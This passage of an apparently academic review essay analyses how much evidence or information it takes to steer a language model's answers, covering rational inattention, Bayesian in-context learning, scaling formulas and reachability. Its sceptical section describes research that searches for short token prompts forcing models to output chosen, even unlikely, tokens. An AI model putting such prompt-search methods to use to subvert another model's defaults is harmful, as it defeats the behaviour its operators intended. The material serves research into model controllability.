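Dean and Neligh's experiments support the general theory better than they support mutual information as the cost. Their subjects saw 100 red and blue balls and had unlimited time to work out, for example, whether 49 or 51 were red. In one experiment, a correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added to the chance of winning $40. The choices of 81% of subjects did not conflict significantly with the general theory, which allows any cost of information.

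Mutual information makes a much narrower prediction, that the log odds of a correct answer should rise in proportion to the reward. Someone who is right 60% of the time for 5 points should be right 96% of the time for 40 points. Most subjects responded less strongly than this. Csaba points out that the rule is rigid, because an extra dollar multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the payoffs initially differ by $1 or $1 million.

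Another experiment, which varied the prior from 0.5 to 0.85, bears directly on the no-attention threshold. In theory, subjects should end up with the same two beliefs as long as the prior lies between them, and should gather no information once it lies outside them. Dean and Neligh call the evidence for this mixed, so the threshold is an uncertain guide even to the human behaviour it was meant to describe.

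Mutual information also does not account for how similar two states are. It implies that telling 50 red balls from 51 is as hard as telling 41 from 60 when the payoffs and probabilities are the same. Subjects did not behave this way with balls, though the assumption was a reasonable approximation in a task with letters of the alphabet. The same problem could arise with prompts. A request from a vegan looks much more like one from a vegetarian than like a request for an answer in Hindi, and assigning the same difficulty to every nat cannot capture that difference.

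These problems have led to several alternatives. Dean and Neligh fit a cost function with a second parameter, which lets attention respond more or less strongly to rewards, and found that it matched their data better. Other economists use cost functions that make similar states harder to tell apart. Csaba replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, from the same family that Dvijotham and Todorov used in control. Under this cost, a reader may learn some facts with certainty, which never happens under a positive mutual-information cost. Each alternative can change both the threshold and the best response to a context, so the figure of 0.88 depends on the choice of cost function as well as on κ.

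### Attention weights are not a price

Some researchers argue that the attention mechanism in transformers shares more than a name with rational inattention. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, call self-attention a special type of rational inattention. Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, give a mathematical version of the argument. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token, divides it by a constant τ, takes the exponential, and scales the results to add up to one. The resulting weights have the same form as the logit rule, and they maximise the average score plus τ times the entropy of the weights.

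The resemblance is real but proves little, because any set of positive weights that add up to one solves a problem of this kind if the scores are set to τ times the logarithms of the weights. Nguyen and Zhu's objective also has no prior over contexts and no average behaviour to serve as the reference. Adding entropy is equivalent, up to a constant, to penalising divergence from equal weights on all tokens, so the objective is closer to KL control with a fixed reference. The constant τ comes from the size of the network's internal vectors, not from a measured cost of information. The weights are also a distribution over earlier tokens, whereas steering concerns the distribution over answers. Nguyen and Zhu applied their safety measure to two small, early models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, but this did not test whether either model trades accuracy against a cost of information.

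Jain and Krishnamurthy also propose a behavioural test based on the two conditions that define the general theory. The first is that no other action would have done better, given what each chosen action reveals about the state. The second is that the agent could not raise its total payoff by swapping the information it used between settings. They illustrate the method with 200 pairs of true and chosen levels from a LLaMA-based agent that sorted text into six levels of hate speech. The reconstructed payoffs were highest for correct classifications, especially of the most toxic text.

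Dean and Neligh set the payoffs themselves, whereas this method infers them from the agent's choices, so its test is much easier to pass. Jain and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that trivial payoffs can satisfy both conditions, so they look for payoffs that pass by the widest margin. Passing shows that some combination of payoffs and costs fits the behaviour, but not that the cost is mutual information or that the model has a no-attention threshold.

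### Supplying a probability changes more than beliefs

The theory separates what a decision maker believes from what it wants. If that separation holds for language models, a prompt that corrects a belief should not change the model's priorities. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four medical diagnosis tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all models from 2025.

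The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, to decide whether to call the patient ill, call the patient not ill, or defer. From these answers they estimated the relative weight the model gave to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The study does not measure κ, because these weights are costs of outcomes rather than of attention, but it does test whether information in a prompt affects the model's decision only by changing its probability of disease.

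Yamin and colleagues then added the correct probability to the prompt and compared the improvement in decisions with two predictions. The first prediction corrected the models' beliefs but kept their estimated costs fixed, and its correlation with the actual improvement was −0.26. The second also re-estimated the costs from the decisions the models made after seeing the probability, and its correlation was 0.75. The second prediction had an advantage because it used the same decisions it was meant to explain. Even so, the first prediction's failure is evidence that the probability changed something besides the models' beliefs. After seeing it, the models behaved as if deferring had become more costly relative to errors.

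Telling a model its own earlier estimate had a similar effect. It substantially changed the implied costs, although it added no new evidence about the patient. The share of decisions that matched the estimated costs and beliefs also rose, from 61–82% to 85–100%.

Inattention might explain part of this. Some models deferred almost every time in the original task, as a reader above the no-attention threshold would. But a model that uses every detail and assigns a very high cost to mistakes would defer just as often, and Yamin and colleagues' method attributes the pattern to the costs of outcomes. Mu and colleagues' framework allows another explanation. It assigns separate costs to taking in information and to using it to choose an action, and a stated probability could reduce the second cost. In that case, the cost of a nat would depend on how the user presents it, and a value of κ estimated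 from one prompt might not apply to another that gives the same evidence in different words.

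## The Bayesian view: context is evidence that must outweigh the prior

A Bayesian reader, unlike the inattentive one, takes in every word of a message and revises its beliefs by exactly as much as the words justify. If language models behave like this, a default is hard to change because the model starts with a strong expectation about what the user wants. Steering the model then requires enough evidence to outweigh that expectation. This amount of evidence differs from the divergence that the control view measures for the same steering.

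### Inferring the concept behind a text

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes that a language model learns from the examples in its context by Bayesian inference. In the paper's illustration, a prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Nobody trained it for this task, but biographies in its pretraining text usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and the same inference works on the prompt.

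Xie and colleagues call the kind of document a latent concept. It determines which words tend to follow which, but the model only ever sees the words. The probability of an answer is therefore an average over concepts:

P(answer | context) = Σ P(answer | concept, context) × P(concept | context).

Examples in the context change the last factor. As they accumulate, nearly all the probability shifts to one concept, and the model answers based on that concept.

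The proof compares each rival concept with the one that generated the examples. After n examples, the rival's relative weight is its relative prior multiplied by exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks to zero, however large its prior. The prompt's format introduces some error because ordinary documents rarely string unrelated examples together, and r settles at a negative value when each example carries enough information to outweigh that error. Each additional token in an example adds information without increasing the error, so longer examples work better.

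The information in this proof is the KL divergence between the distributions of texts that two concepts would produce, which is different from the KL divergence that defines the shift. It equals the average evidence that a text from one concept provides against the other. The 0.22 nats from each of the vegan's ordinary recipes is an example.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small networks trained from scratch on artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but not when the training text came from a single concept or the prompts came from concepts absent from training. Evidence can only raise the probability of a concept that the model already has, much as a controller cannot produce an outcome with a passive probability of zero.

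This theory covers only pretraining, and its prior is the frequency of each concept in the pretraining text. Applying it to a chat assistant also requires assuming that post-training raised the prior of the assistant's usual behaviour, though post-training may also have changed other things.

### Adding evidence to the prior

Let c be the concept under which the model gives the target answer, c′ the alternative, and x the context. Bayes' rule gives

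P(c|x) / P(c′|x) = [P(c) / P(c′)] × [P(x|c) / P(x|c′)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

posterior log odds = prior log odds + evidence.

This is the sum that Turing used for the man who may have died of heart failure. The evidence E needed to raise a probability from p to q is therefore

E = ln[q/(1 − q)] − ln[p/(1 − p)].

Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.9 means raising the odds from 1/99 to 9, a factor of 891, which takes ln 891 = 6.79 nats of evidence. Starting from 0.4, the odds must rise from 2/3 to 9, a factor of 13.5, which takes 2.60 nats.

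p and q are the probabilities of a concept, and they equal the probabilities of an answer only if c always leads to the target answer and c′ never does. Suppose instead that the model suggests a vegan recipe 95% of the time when it treats the user as vegan and 5% of the time otherwise. If the default probability of a vegan recipe is 0.1, the prior probability that the user is vegan is only 0.056. The six-word instruction provides 6.91 nats of evidence, which raises the probability that the user is vegan to 0.98 and the probability of a vegan recipe to 0.93. The log odds of the recipe rise by only 4.86 nats, and no amount of evidence can raise its probability above 0.95.

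If there are two concepts and the context affects the answer only through the concept, the log odds of the answer never shift by more than the amount of evidence. The formula for E then gives the minimum evidence needed.

### Why the shift is smaller than the evidence

A short identity links the evidence to the KL divergence. Add the divergence of the steered answer from the default to the divergence in the opposite order:

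q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] + p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The first and third terms combine to (q − p) ln(q/p), and the other two to −(q − p) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]. Taking out the common factor leaves

(q − p) × {ln(q/p) − ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]} = (q − p) × E.

The evidence multiplied by the change in probability, q − p, thus equals the sum of the two divergences. For the move from 0.01 to 0.9, the divergences are 3.82 and 2.22 nats, and dividing their sum by 0.89 gives 6.79 nats of evidence. Because neither divergence can be negative and q − p is less than one, the shift is always smaller than the evidence when the target's probability rises.

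Todorov's formulation assigns each outcome the log ratio of its new probability to its old one, which here is 4.50 nats for the target and −2.29 for the alternative. The shift is the average of these two values, weighted by the new probabilities, while the evidence is the difference between them, 6.79 nats.

How much harder a confident default appears to override than an uncertain one depends on the measure. The table compares a confident default, which gives the target a probability of 0.01, with an uncertain one, which gives it 0.4.

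| Desired probability | Evidence from 0.01 (nats) | Evidence from 0.4 (nats) | Ratio | Shift from 0.01 (nats) | Shift from 0.4 (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.60 | 0.41 | 11 | 1.61 | 0.02 | 79 |
| 0.9 | 6.79 | 2.60 | 2.6 | 3.82 | 0.55 | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.19 | 5.00 | 1.8 | 4.50 | 0.86 | 5.3 |
| 0.999 | 11.50 | 7.31 | 1.6 | 4.59 | 0.91 | 5.1 |

For a desired probability of 0.9, moving the confident default takes 2.6 times as much evidence as moving the uncertain one, but 6.9 times as much divergence. As the desired probability rises, both defaults require more evidence, but the difference between them stays at 4.19 nats, so the ratio falls towards one. The divergence for each default levels off at the target's surprisal, and the ratio never falls below about five. A researcher who reports that one default is "five times harder" to move than another therefore has to name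 both the measure and the desired probability.

### From evidence to a number of examples

Bigelow and colleagues turned the Bayesian sum into a formula for the number of examples a prompt needs. Their prompts ask whether a statement is something the model would say and supply the answer that a particular persona would give. Half of those answers are Yes and half are No, so a model cannot match the persona by repeating one word. The formula has four parts:

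1. The prior log odds of the persona are b, which is negative if the model rarely behaves that way.
2. Each example that fits the persona counts against the alternative by the same amount. N examples would therefore provide evidence in proportion to N.
3. Earlier studies had found that predictions improve with context along a power law. To match them, Bigelow and colleagues discount the evidence by a factor that shrinks as N^(−α). The evidence becomes γN^(1−α), where γ is the evidence from the first example and α sets how quickly later ones lose value.
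4. Adding a steering vector of strength m to the model's activations contributes a·m. This assumes that the network represents the persona as a direction, along which log odds rise in proportion to distance.

Together these give

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

The persona becomes more probable than the alternative when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

With invented values of γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5 and no steering vector, the crossover comes at (6/1.5)² = 16 examples if b is −6, and at (3/1.5)² = 4 examples if b is −3.

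| Examples | Log odds if b = −6 | Probability | Log odds if b = −3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 36 | 3 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.998 |

The more confident default needs twice the evidence to reach even chances and four times as many examples, while the shift is 2.7 times as large. The number of examples grows faster than the evidence because later examples add less: the first provides 1.5 nats and the sixteenth only 0.19. A steering vector that contributes 3 nats would have the same effect as raising b from −6 to −3, so twelve fewer examples would be needed.

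### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas that post-trained models rarely adopt, such as one that believes life has no meaning. For each persona, they averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random sequences at each combination of 25 context lengths and 29 steering strengths. They then modeled the resulting 725 averages with the formula, which has four constants.

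For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities on held-out data, averaged over the personas, was 0.98, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. Among models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B had correlations of 0.98 for probabilities and 0.91 for crossover points, and Gemma-2-9B had 0.97 for both. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B had a correlation of 0.98 for probabilities and needed only a few examples to match a persona. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the models readily show by default.

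The researchers also tried a task without personas, in which the model had to learn rotated meanings for the labels Positive, Neutral and Negative when applied to sentences about finance. The correlation was 0.96, though the model needed many more examples than for a persona. The task has three possible answers, but the formula compares only two concepts, the usual meanings of the labels and the rotated ones.

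These correlations are strong evidence that the effects of examples and steering vectors add in log odds over a moderate range. At large steering strengths the formula breaks down, and the answers drift back to chance. The fits are weaker evidence about longer prompts, because each one used the full range of context lengths and the held-out data consisted of neighbouring steering strengths. The test therefore did not show whether a fit to prompts with 5 examples would predict the effect of 50. The formula also describes averages better than individual prompts, as the researchers acknowledge.

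A Bayesian reader of independent examples would have an α of zero, so the formula's discount comes from observed learning curves rather than Bayes' rule. The constants also had to be fitted separately for each persona and model. Even if b could be read from the default distribution, γ and α could not, so the default distribution alone does not determine how many examples are needed.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to explain where the prior comes from. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, without post-training, random walks through a network of sixteen words, arranged as either a ring with 16 links or a grid with 24, and measured how often it predicted a valid next word. They then fitted the same kind of curve, letting the prior fall with the number of bits needed to list the links, which was 64 for the ring and 96 for the grid. The fitted prior was lower for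 the grid, as it would be if the model penalised complex hypotheses.

Two networks are too few to establish that complexity is the cause. The ring has fewer links, so a walk of a given length repeats each one more often, and a model that only copied recent word pairs might also learn it sooner. Copying alone is a less likely explanation for the other experiments by Kowalyshyn and colleagues. When they replaced late-layer activations in a walk through one network with activations from the other, the model favoured neighbours from the second network, even across links that had not appeared in the first walk. They conclude that the model both infers structure and copies local patterns.

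### A law with constant evidence per example

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a different curve from Bayes' rule. It has three kinds of constant. The priors ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the initial probabilities of the task that the examples demonstrate and of the alternative. The per-example probabilities P₊ and P₋ are how probable a typical example is under each. The efficiency coefficient K adjusts for how much the model learns from one example. After n examples, the expected probability of the next matching answer is

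[ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)].

The expression is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the current probabilities of the two tasks. The log odds of the demonstrated task are

ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn ln(P₊/P₋),

so every example provides the same evidence, K ln(P₊/P₋). Suppose the prior is 0.01, P₊ is 0.9, P₋ is 0.3 and K is 1. Each example then provides 1.10 nats, and the fifth takes the task past even chances. The probability of the next matching answer is 0.31 with no examples, 0.57 after four and 0.89 after eight, and it can never exceed 0.9. Halving K doubles the number of examples needed for the same result.

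Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models that they trained on the kind of artificial text Xie and colleagues used, where the true priors are known. The fitted priors were roughly equal, like the true ones, and K rose with the length of the examples. They then fitted several curves to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The error, as a fraction of the average probability, was 0.049 for the Bayesian law and 0.062 for a power law, the best of the three non-Bayesian curves. The advantage disappeared when they fitted the first 20% instead, and at least one rival then did slightly better in each of the three largest models.

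The curves also fit real models about equally well. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve with no assumptions about inference. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it, because other curves fit equally well.

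The length of prompt needed depends heavily on the choice of curve. If every example adds the same amount of evidence, doubling the missing log odds doubles the number of examples needed. With Bigelow and colleagues' discount and an α of 0.5, it quadruples the number. Both curves start from the same Bayesian sum, so the same total evidence can require different numbers of examples.

### The same probability can rest on different evidence

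When there are only two concepts, the log odds contain everything a Bayesian needs to predict the effect of new evidence, but with more than two, the default probability is not enough. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with coins of unknown bias. An observer who starts out considering every bias equally likely and then sees k heads in n tosses should give heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty therefore both give 0.5. If twelve of the next sixteen tosses are heads, the observer who had seen two tosses moves to 0.70, a change of 0.85 in log odds, while the one who had seen forty moves only to 0.57, a change of 0.28.

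Bayes' rule still holds for any two particular biases. The observers differ because each one's answer averages over all possible biases, and the second observer has already ruled out most of the extreme ones. Similarly, two uncertain defaults can look identical but respond very differently to a prompt.

Li and colleagues then measured how firmly language models hold such beliefs. They gave nine open-weight models (8 billion to 397 billion parameters) either a record of 64 tosses or a one-line summary of the counts, then showed them 16 new tosses. They used the size of the revision to calculate how many new tosses the old belief was worth. An ideal observer would score 64 in both cases. The models' scores ranged from 20 to 53 after the record and from 9 to 151 after the summary, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

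This is a serious problem for the idea that a model keeps a running total of evidence. Li and colleagues propose that it instead re-estimates the answer from the text each time. In support of this explanation, the 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form when three of the models wrote out the counts before answering.

The experiments also limit the claim that a steering vector changes the prior. A vector that stays in place while the model reads adds a constant to the log odds, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts. Li and colleagues also added a vector only once, at the end of a record. In two 8-billion-parameter models, this produced the intended answer at first, but after sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the effect remained in one model and at most 24% in the other. For the corresponding difference between real records, 42% and 43% remained. In a 27-billion-parameter model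 with a different architecture, the vector's effect lasted about as well as a real record's.

### Evidence in the text and evidence the model takes from it

A change in a model's log odds measures how strongly the model reacted to a text, but the evidence in the text can be stronger or weaker than that reaction. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured this difference on biological hypotheses, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain cell type. They showed models up to sixteen related experimental results, one at a time, and recorded the change in the log odds of the stated probability after each. They then checked how much more often hypotheses proved true after large updates than after small ones.

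Every model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, updated more than the outcomes justified. When Qwen3 answered without reasoning, its updates were about eight times too large. Further training that rewarded accurate probabilities brought one version's updates close to the correct size. These figures come from probabilities the models stated in words, so they do not show how much the same outcomes would change other kinds of answer.

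Bigelow and colleagues' γ describes a model's reaction to an example, so it depends on both what the example contains and how the model uses it. A user who wants a particular answer needs a large enough reaction, whether or not the text justifies it. But the reaction has to be measured on each model, whereas the 6.91 nats in the vegan's instruction depend only on who writes such sentences.

### A minimum length

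Evidence also sets a lower limit on the length of a prompt. Because token probabilities multiply, the evidence in a text is the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of its tokens. If no token can carry more than β nats, a text of L tokens carries at most βL. Raising the target's probability from p to q then requires

L ≥ {ln[q/(1 − q)] − ln[p/(1 − p)]} / β.

With a β of 0.5, raising a behaviour's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 requires at least 14 tokens, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 requires at least 6. Researchers proved a theorem of this kind in 2023 for models whose output is a mixture of different behaviours.

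The lower limit applies to examples as well as tokens, and it can be far below the number needed. In the worked example of Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the first example provides 1.5 nats and no later example provides more. The limit is therefore four examples for the more confident default and two for the less confident one, whereas the formula gives sixteen and four. Because the limit is proportional to the missing log odds, it understates how many more examples a confident default requires when later examples provide less evidence.

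β is also hard to find for ordinary text. The vegan's instruction carries 6.91 nats in six words, so at least one of those words must carry 1.15 nats or more. If β is 1.15 nats per word, raising the probability of a vegan recipe from 0.1 to 0.5 takes at least two words, whereas the earlier calculation gave ten ordinary recipes.

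## The sceptical view: no single number gives the price of steering

The Bayesian view gives a useful minimum prompt length only if no single token can carry much evidence. Computer searches have found prompts of a few tokens that overturn very strong defaults, so this condition is doubtful. This is one of four objections to the idea that a single number can measure how much evidence steering takes. The others are that no prompt can produce some targets, that "evidence" may be just another name for the change in the answer, and that the number depends on how the experimenter measures it.

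### Short prompts with large effects

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for the shortest prompt that would make a model produce a chosen next token. Their search program put up to ten tokens in front of each Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens, and succeeded if the chosen token became the most probable next one. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all early models without post-training.

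The search succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that really came next in the passage. It succeeded at least 85% of the time in every model when the target was one of the 75 tokens with the highest default probabilities. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, down to the least likely token, the search reached only 46% of them in Falcon-7b. But the length of the successful prompts had almost no relation to the target's default rank. Some of the least likely tokens needed a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

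If surprisal determined prompt length, low-ranked targets should have needed longer prompts. But the comparison of lengths leaves out more than half of the targets, because the search never reached them. In Falcon-7b, the success rate fell from 89% for the 75 likeliest tokens to 46% for random ones, so a target's initial probability did affect whether ten tokens were enough. The experiment also did not measure how much the prompt changed that probability. It checked only whether the target ranked first, which can happen at a probability of 0.1 as well as 0.9.

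The best reply is that a short string can carry a lot of evidence. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 18 billion billion different four-token strings, and the search picks out a very unusual one. A single token that is a million times more probable under one hypothesis than under its rival carries 13.8 nats. Short prompts can therefore have large effects without violating Bayes' rule. On this view, evidence is still a usable measure but prompt length is not, because one token carrying 13.8 nats can be enough to raise a probability from 0.01 to 0.9.

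People also cannot search for prompts as a computer does. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), 62 participants tried to make a language model turn one headline into another. They had five attempts and could not use words from the goal headline. Other people judged the last attempt closer to the goal than the first only about half the time. For most users, the effort of steering includes finding the prompt, and neither the prompt's length nor the evidence it provides measures that effort.

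### Reachability

Control theorists call an output *reachable* from a given starting point if some permitted input produces it. Reachability concerns whether steering is possible at all, rather than how much evidence it takes. Bhargava and colleagues add a limit on prompt length. They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of passage-target pairs if, for all but at most a fraction ε of the pairs, some prompt of at most k tokens makes the model produce the target. When the target was the token that actually followed the passage, Falcon-7b was controllable at k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

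A failed search does not prove that a target is unreachable, since a better search might have found a prompt that reaches it. Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit for a single attention layer, but they did not extend the proof to a whole model. The effect of k added tokens on the layer's output grows at most in proportion to k, so if the existing text pushes the output too far in another direction, k tokens cannot cancel it.

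*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) offers a toolkit that needs only a model's outputs. The experimenter chooses a set of opening contexts, a set of prompts and a property to measure, such as the length of the answer. The toolkit then tries prompts at random and records the resulting values of that property.

If a value appears with probability p or more in each trial, the chance of not seeing it in m trials is at most (1 − p)^m. With N possible values, the chance of missing at least one value this likely is at most N(1 − p)^m. For ten values, each appearing at least 5% of the time, 104 trials bring this chance below 5%. Repeating the procedure from many opening contexts shows which values are reachable from nearly all of them.

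Using the toolkit, Cheng and colleagues found large differences between models and tasks. They asked three small post-trained models for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1, and told them after each attempt how far off they were. Without examples, none of the models covered the whole scale within five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked for an even or odd number or for a text of a given length, but inaccurate on formality.

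A model can also cover much of the scale without reliably hitting the requested point. Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage rose with size, but even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with the 0.33 expected from random answers.

These results hold only for the chosen openings, prompts and measure. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some prompt could produce even the extremes of formality, so "not controllable" here means that the tested form of request did not work reliably. Reachability avoids measuring how much evidence steering takes, but it depends just as much on the set-up.

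### Targets that no prompt can produce

In the control view, a finite amount of evidence is enough to steer the model to any answer to which the default gives some probability. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail when the user can only prompt the model and the target is a distribution over long sequences.

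Their example is a predictor trained on flips of many different coins. It starts by giving equal weight to every value of θ, the probability of heads, like the observer in Li and colleagues' coin example. A prompt is a series of flips. If the target is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a long enough prompt with 20% heads will move almost all the weight close to θ = 0.2. Reaching this target therefore takes a finite amount of evidence, which rises with the accuracy the user wants.

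Suppose the target is a mixture in which the coin has either θ = 0.2 or θ = 0.8, with equal chances. After a prompt with k heads in n flips, the predictor's belief about θ is proportional to θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k). The logarithm of this expression is k ln θ + (n − k) ln(1 − θ), which curves downwards everywhere and so has a single peak, at θ = k/n. No prompt can produce the target's two peaks, and a longer prompt only makes the single peak narrower.

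The difference shows up in later predictions. Someone who knows that the coin is one of these two and sees five heads and three tails should give heads a probability of 0.76 on the next flip. After the same flips, the trained predictor gives 0.60 without a prompt and 0.56 with a balanced prompt of three heads and three tails.

The KL divergence does not indicate which target a prompt can reach. Over 50 flips, the two-coin mixture, which is impossible to reach, diverges from the default by only about 0.8 nats. The single coin diverges by about 1.5 nats, even though a prompt can get as close to it as the user likes.

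Genewein and colleagues tested this on a small transformer and a small LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence step by step). For the single coin, none of the 64 possible six-flip prompts produced optimal predictions, which is unsurprising for such short prompts. A "soft" prompt of six freely chosen vectors did produce them. For the two-coin mixture, soft prompts improved predictions but never made them optimal, even with 25 vectors. Training all the weights further did, because training can replace the predictor's prior, whereas a prompt can only update it.

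There are exceptions. For example, if the training coins had only been θ = 1/3 or θ = 2/3, a balanced prompt would leave both equally likely, and the two-coin target would be within reach. A second kind of target is out of reach because it requires behaviour unlike anything in training, like the concepts absent from the training data in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

Genewein and colleagues also give the strongest reply. They prove that a prompt can bring an idealised predictor, one that gives some weight to every computable distribution, as close as desired to any of those distributions, including the two-coin mixture. The prompt may have to be extremely long, and whether a short one would do is an open problem. Large language models may be closer to this ideal than to the coin predictor, since a user can describe a two-coin mixture in one sentence. Whether a finite amount of evidence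 can steer a model to a target then depends on what the model learned in training, which cannot be inferred from its default distribution.

The objection is weaker for a single answer, because on the first flip the two-coin mixture gives a fifty-fifty chance, the same as the default. The limit matters when a user wants the model to keep several possibilities open and choose between them as a conversation goes on.

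### The best prompt depends on the training mix

Even when a target is reachable, the most efficient prompt may look nothing like it. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) studied a predictor trained on sequences of ones and zeros from two sources, one producing 20% ones and the other 70%. The best prompt for making it behave like the 70% source is all ones, rather than the series with 70% ones that a user would naturally supply.

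This is because a 1 is 3.5 times as probable under the 70% source as under the 20% source, so each 1 adds 1.25 nats of evidence for the 70% source, and each 0 subtracts 0.98. Five 1s provide 6.26 nats, more than the 5.83 provided by ten symbols in the typical proportion of seven 1s and three 0s. A predictor trained on all possible proportions would need a different prompt for the same target, because a prompt of all 1s would lead it to expect nearly all 1s.

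Wenliang and colleagues also used a gambling game with two slot machines whose chances of paying out were unknown. They trained predictors on games by players of varying skill, then prompted them with eight moves and their results. An expert player's moves were a worse prompt than the best sequence found by exhaustive search, which achieved the same winnings at a quarter of the length.

Finding the best prompt also takes a lot of data. In an experiment with film reviews and real language models, the researchers needed about 1,700 reviews to identify the best of their candidate prompts even half the time. The best prompt's tone did not always match that of the reviews they wanted.

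These results weaken any claim that the best prompt has a predictable length, but they are less of a problem for claims about prompts that are merely good. In several experiments, many prompts performed almost as well as the best one, which is partly why the best was hard to identify. The amount of evidence needed for a good result could still be stable even if the best prompt changes from one sample to the next.

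### Circular evidence

Suppose an experimenter measures the log odds of an answer before and after a prompt, and calls the difference the prompt's evidence. The Bayesian sum then holds by definition for every prompt and every model. "This prompt worked because it carried a lot of evidence" would mean only that the prompt worked. The reply to Bhargava and colleagues has this weakness, since nobody independently measured the evidence in their short prompts.

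One response is to fit a formula on some contexts and use it to predict the effect of others, as Bigelow and colleagues did for the point at which a model adopts a persona. But a successful prediction shows only that the effects follow a regular curve. In Arora and colleagues' tests, curves with no Bayesian interpretation did about as well.

Calculating the evidence from the context alone is a stronger test. With Wenliang and colleagues' two sources, the prompt "one, one, zero" gives 1.52 nats of evidence for the 70% source. If both sources were equally likely at the start, the next symbol should be a one with probability 0.61. This prediction uses only the text and the training mix, so the predictor's output could prove it wrong.

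For ordinary language the training mix is unknown, but an experimenter can still score a message separately from the answer. One method is to place "The user is vegan" before the message, record the log probability that a language model gives to the message's words, and repeat this with "The user is not vegan". The difference between the two log probabilities is the score. A test of the Bayesian view could then run as follows:

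1. Collect several hundred messages of different lengths that bear on diet, and score each one.
2. For a random half of them, measure how far the message moves the log odds of a vegan recipe, and fit a line that relates this change to the score.
3. Keep the line fixed and predict the changes for the other half, then for requests with a different default.
4. Compare the errors with those of two simpler predictions, one based on the number of tokens and one that assumes the same change for every message.

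Such a test must use different statements to steer a model and to question it, as the benchmark by Miehling and colleagues already does. If the score predicts no better than the number of tokens, evidence doesn't help explain the result. If it predicts well and the slope of the line is the same everywhere, a nat has a fixed effect on that model. If the slope changes with the topic, the effect of a nat would have to be measured again for each topic.

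What the test measures also depends on how the messages are scored. If the same model scores the messages and answers the requests, the test shows whether its probabilities are consistent with one another. Scores based on what vegans and other people actually write would show whether the model draws the conclusion the text justifies. In both versions, the result depends on which two descriptions of the user the experimenter compares.

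### Choices that change the number

Suppose the test succeeds. The figure in nats would still depend on several decisions that have little to do with the user's effort.

Sampling temperature is one of them. The program divides the token scores by this number before turning them into probabilities, so low temperatures favour the most likely answers. For example, the target answer to a yes/no question might have a probability of 0.1 at the standard temperature of 1.

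| Temperature | Probability of the target | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 4.41 |
| 0 (always the likeliest answer) | 0 | infinite |

Every row uses the same model and question. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt brings the answer's probability to 50%, but the log odds change by twice as many nats at a temperature of 0.5 as at 1.

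The result also depends on the kind of answer measured. Bhargava and colleagues measured a single token. Miehling and colleagues measured yes-or-no answers, which they acknowledge only approximate how a model behaves in free text. For longer answers, the divergence also includes differences in wording that the user does not care about. Prompt lengths in tokens are also hard to compare across models. Llama's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens and Falcon's more than twice as many, so ten tokens are not the same amount of text in both.

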